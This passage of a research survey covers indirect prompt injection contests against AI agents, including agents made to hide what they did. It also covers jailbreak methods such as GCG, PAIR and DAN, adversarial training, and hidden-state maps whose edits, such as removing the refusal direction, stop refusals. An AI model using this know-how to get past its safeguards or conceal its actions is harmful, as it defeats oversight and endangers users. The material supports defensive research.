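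*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could use only indirect injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

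The earlier 12.7% counted sessions, so it can't be compared directly with these much lower rates. Per attempt, the overall rate was about 3.4% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The tasks and rules also differed, so the two competitions don't show whether models have improved.

The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were again slightly less vulnerable. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a substantial benefit from capability or with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell with model size, from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

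The choice of attack affects these results as much as it affects those for image classifiers. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. A test made up of attacks developed on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

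### Newer models and targeted training

The models in both competitions are now old. The security company Gray Swan, which runs the competitions, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Later studies still find only a weak link between capability and attack success. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, on long tasks that require typing commands into a computer. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores.

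They also found that robustness can change a great deal without any change to the model. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although it made some models less useful.

Recent models resist old attacks better. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed set of injections succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 30.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini in a different setup. But testing with a fixed set doesn't measure how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

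OpenAI has used adversarial training against such attackers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. In July 2026 they called GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection, but added that robustness "remains far from solved". The attacker reliably broke models up to GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had been training its models against weaker versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. Stronger attacks also break image classifiers that were trained only against weak ones.

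### Robustness tests that measure capability

Some tests of robustness do follow capability closely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

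$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v$ is the first principal component of the rescaled scores, which accounts for 70.8% of their variation. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, scored so that higher always means safer. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Test | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (language) | 0.82 |
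| AdvGLUE (language) | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ (language) | 0.46 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| TAP jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | 0.98 |
| PGD on ImageNet, 8/255 | −0.42 |

ANLI and AdvGLUE contain questions that people or programs selected or altered to fool earlier language models. For newer models, these are mostly ordinary hard questions. The alterations in AdvGLUE barely affect how closely scores track capability, since scores on the original benchmark's questions have a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as scores on the altered ones. Jailbreak tests are different because a model fails them by complying with a request it should refuse, and greater knowledge doesn't prevent that.

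In this table, a negative correlation means that more capable models were easier to jailbreak, whereas in the agent studies more capable models were slightly harder to attack. The evidence for either direction is weak. If the jailbreak tests covered all 26 models, only the TAP result would be statistically significant. The PGD correlation is negative across 63 adversarially trained models, but the correlation among 17 defended ImageNet models at 4/255 is 0.73, so the result there also depends on the choice of models and perturbation budget.

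### Model size with and without defensive training

Howe and colleagues studied model size more systematically, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models for classification tasks such as detecting spam, without any adversarial defence.

On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack success rate. The smallest and largest Pythia models differed by only about one point in clean accuracy on spam. Size made no difference to robustness on a task that involved comparing word lengths.

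Size helped more consistently when models had safety training. The chat versions of Qwen2.5, trained to refuse harmful requests, were steadily harder to jailbreak at larger sizes. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

The attacker kept an advantage at every model size tested. On the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

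### A map of accepted and refused prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden states correspond to an image classifier's features. The hidden state at the last token of a prompt can depend on all the tokens before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole prompt.

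In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) mapped the last-layer states of this token in several chat models, including two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They fitted PCA to 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with similar formats and lengths, then placed the jailbreak prompts on the resulting map. The jailbreak prompts therefore couldn't change the layout, whereas adding points to a t-SNE map can.

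In the Llama models, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate groups. Lin and colleagues measured how far jailbreaks were from the centre of the harmless group, along the line joining the two centres. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the centres were 90.5 units apart.

| Attack | Successes out of 100 | Original requests | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40 | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 |
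| AutoDAN | 11 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 46.1 |
| PAIR | 6 | 85.0 | 37.5 | 28.9 |

For each attack, the successful prompts were on average closer to the harmless group than the failed ones. The exception was Gemma, whose two groups overlapped heavily and whose successful PAIR prompts were slightly farther from the harmless group than the failed ones. In all three Llama models and Gemma, the failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless group than the successful GCG prompts, so position on this line can't by itself explain which attacks succeed.

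Lin and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing two attacks so that they pushed prompts towards the harmless group. GCG's success rate rose from 41.0% to 69.4% on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 26.2% to 62.3% on the larger one. AutoDAN's results were mixed, and its success rate fell from 59.8% to 46.2% on Gemma. These results are better evidence than the picture alone, but the attacks changed the prompts and did not edit the hidden states directly, so other effects of the new wording could have contributed.

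### Whether the map shows harmfulness

The separation between harmless and harmful prompts might reflect their phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the same kind of hidden states. One classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had 99.5% accuracy on data similar to its training data, but it correctly classified only 29.0% and 41.7% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

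Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, such as by replacing "bomb" with "bread". In one test, a classifier still labelled 79% of the rewritten requests as malicious. After the harmless requests were paraphrased, it correctly labelled 96.0% of them as harmless. The matched formats and lengths in Lin and colleagues' prompt sets reduce this sensitivity to wording but may not remove it.

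The map also depends on the layer and token. In the PCA maps in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks lie between the two groups at layer 5 but inside the harmful group by layer 15. This is apparently the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found at the last layer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), suggest how both patterns can arise. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model then accepted were close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens, they were close to other accepted requests. A map made at the later position partly repeats the outcome, because it places prompts that the model is about to accept near each other. This may explain part of Lin and colleagues' result.

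Zhao and colleagues checked the distinction by editing hidden states. They computed one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates refused from accepted ones. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their slides. The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

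Edits made for other purposes can also move prompts on a t-SNE map. *Steering Externalities* (2026) maps layer 30 before and after edits meant to make a model more compliant or answer in a particular data format. After the compliance edit, 60.8% of harmful prompts were on the harmless side of the map, and after the format edit, 58.2% were. Because t-SNE distorts distances, these shares need checking in the original hidden states.

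### A newer map with two chosen axes

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used harmfulness and refusal as the two axes of a map. They calculated each direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, by subtracting the average hidden state of one group from that of the other and scaling the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

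The harmfulness direction uses the last token of the request, and the refusal direction uses a formatting token after it. The main map shows layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions are clearly separate, but they nearly coincide at layer 12.

| Prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Present | Present |
| Harmless requests | Absent | Absent |
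| Successful DAN jailbreaks | Present | Suppressed |
| Successful PAIR jailbreaks | Suppressed | Present |
| Successful CodeAttack jailbreaks | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Successful attacks therefore have no single region of their own on this map. The PAIR results also conflict with Chua and colleagues' general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal, because the refusal signal is present and the model complies anyway. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in the model's answers too, at the token where they peaked for each kind of attack. Both were strong for DAN and PAIR, so the harmfulness signal that PAIR suppresses in the prompt returns while the model is answering.

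These axes have a fixed meaning, unlike those of a t-SNE map, but they don't show changes in other directions. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the axes may partly reflect differences in phrasing, the problem Wang and colleagues identified.

Chua and colleagues then trained the model to produce both signals together on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. The average attack success rate fell to about a fifth of its original level for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, so the fall alone doesn't prove that linking the two signals caused it.

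Chua and colleagues cite earlier experiments that give more direct evidence for the refusal axis. Removing the refusal direction from a model's hidden states stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. These experiments show that the direction affects refusals, but not that the three kinds of jailbreak succeed because of their positions on the map.
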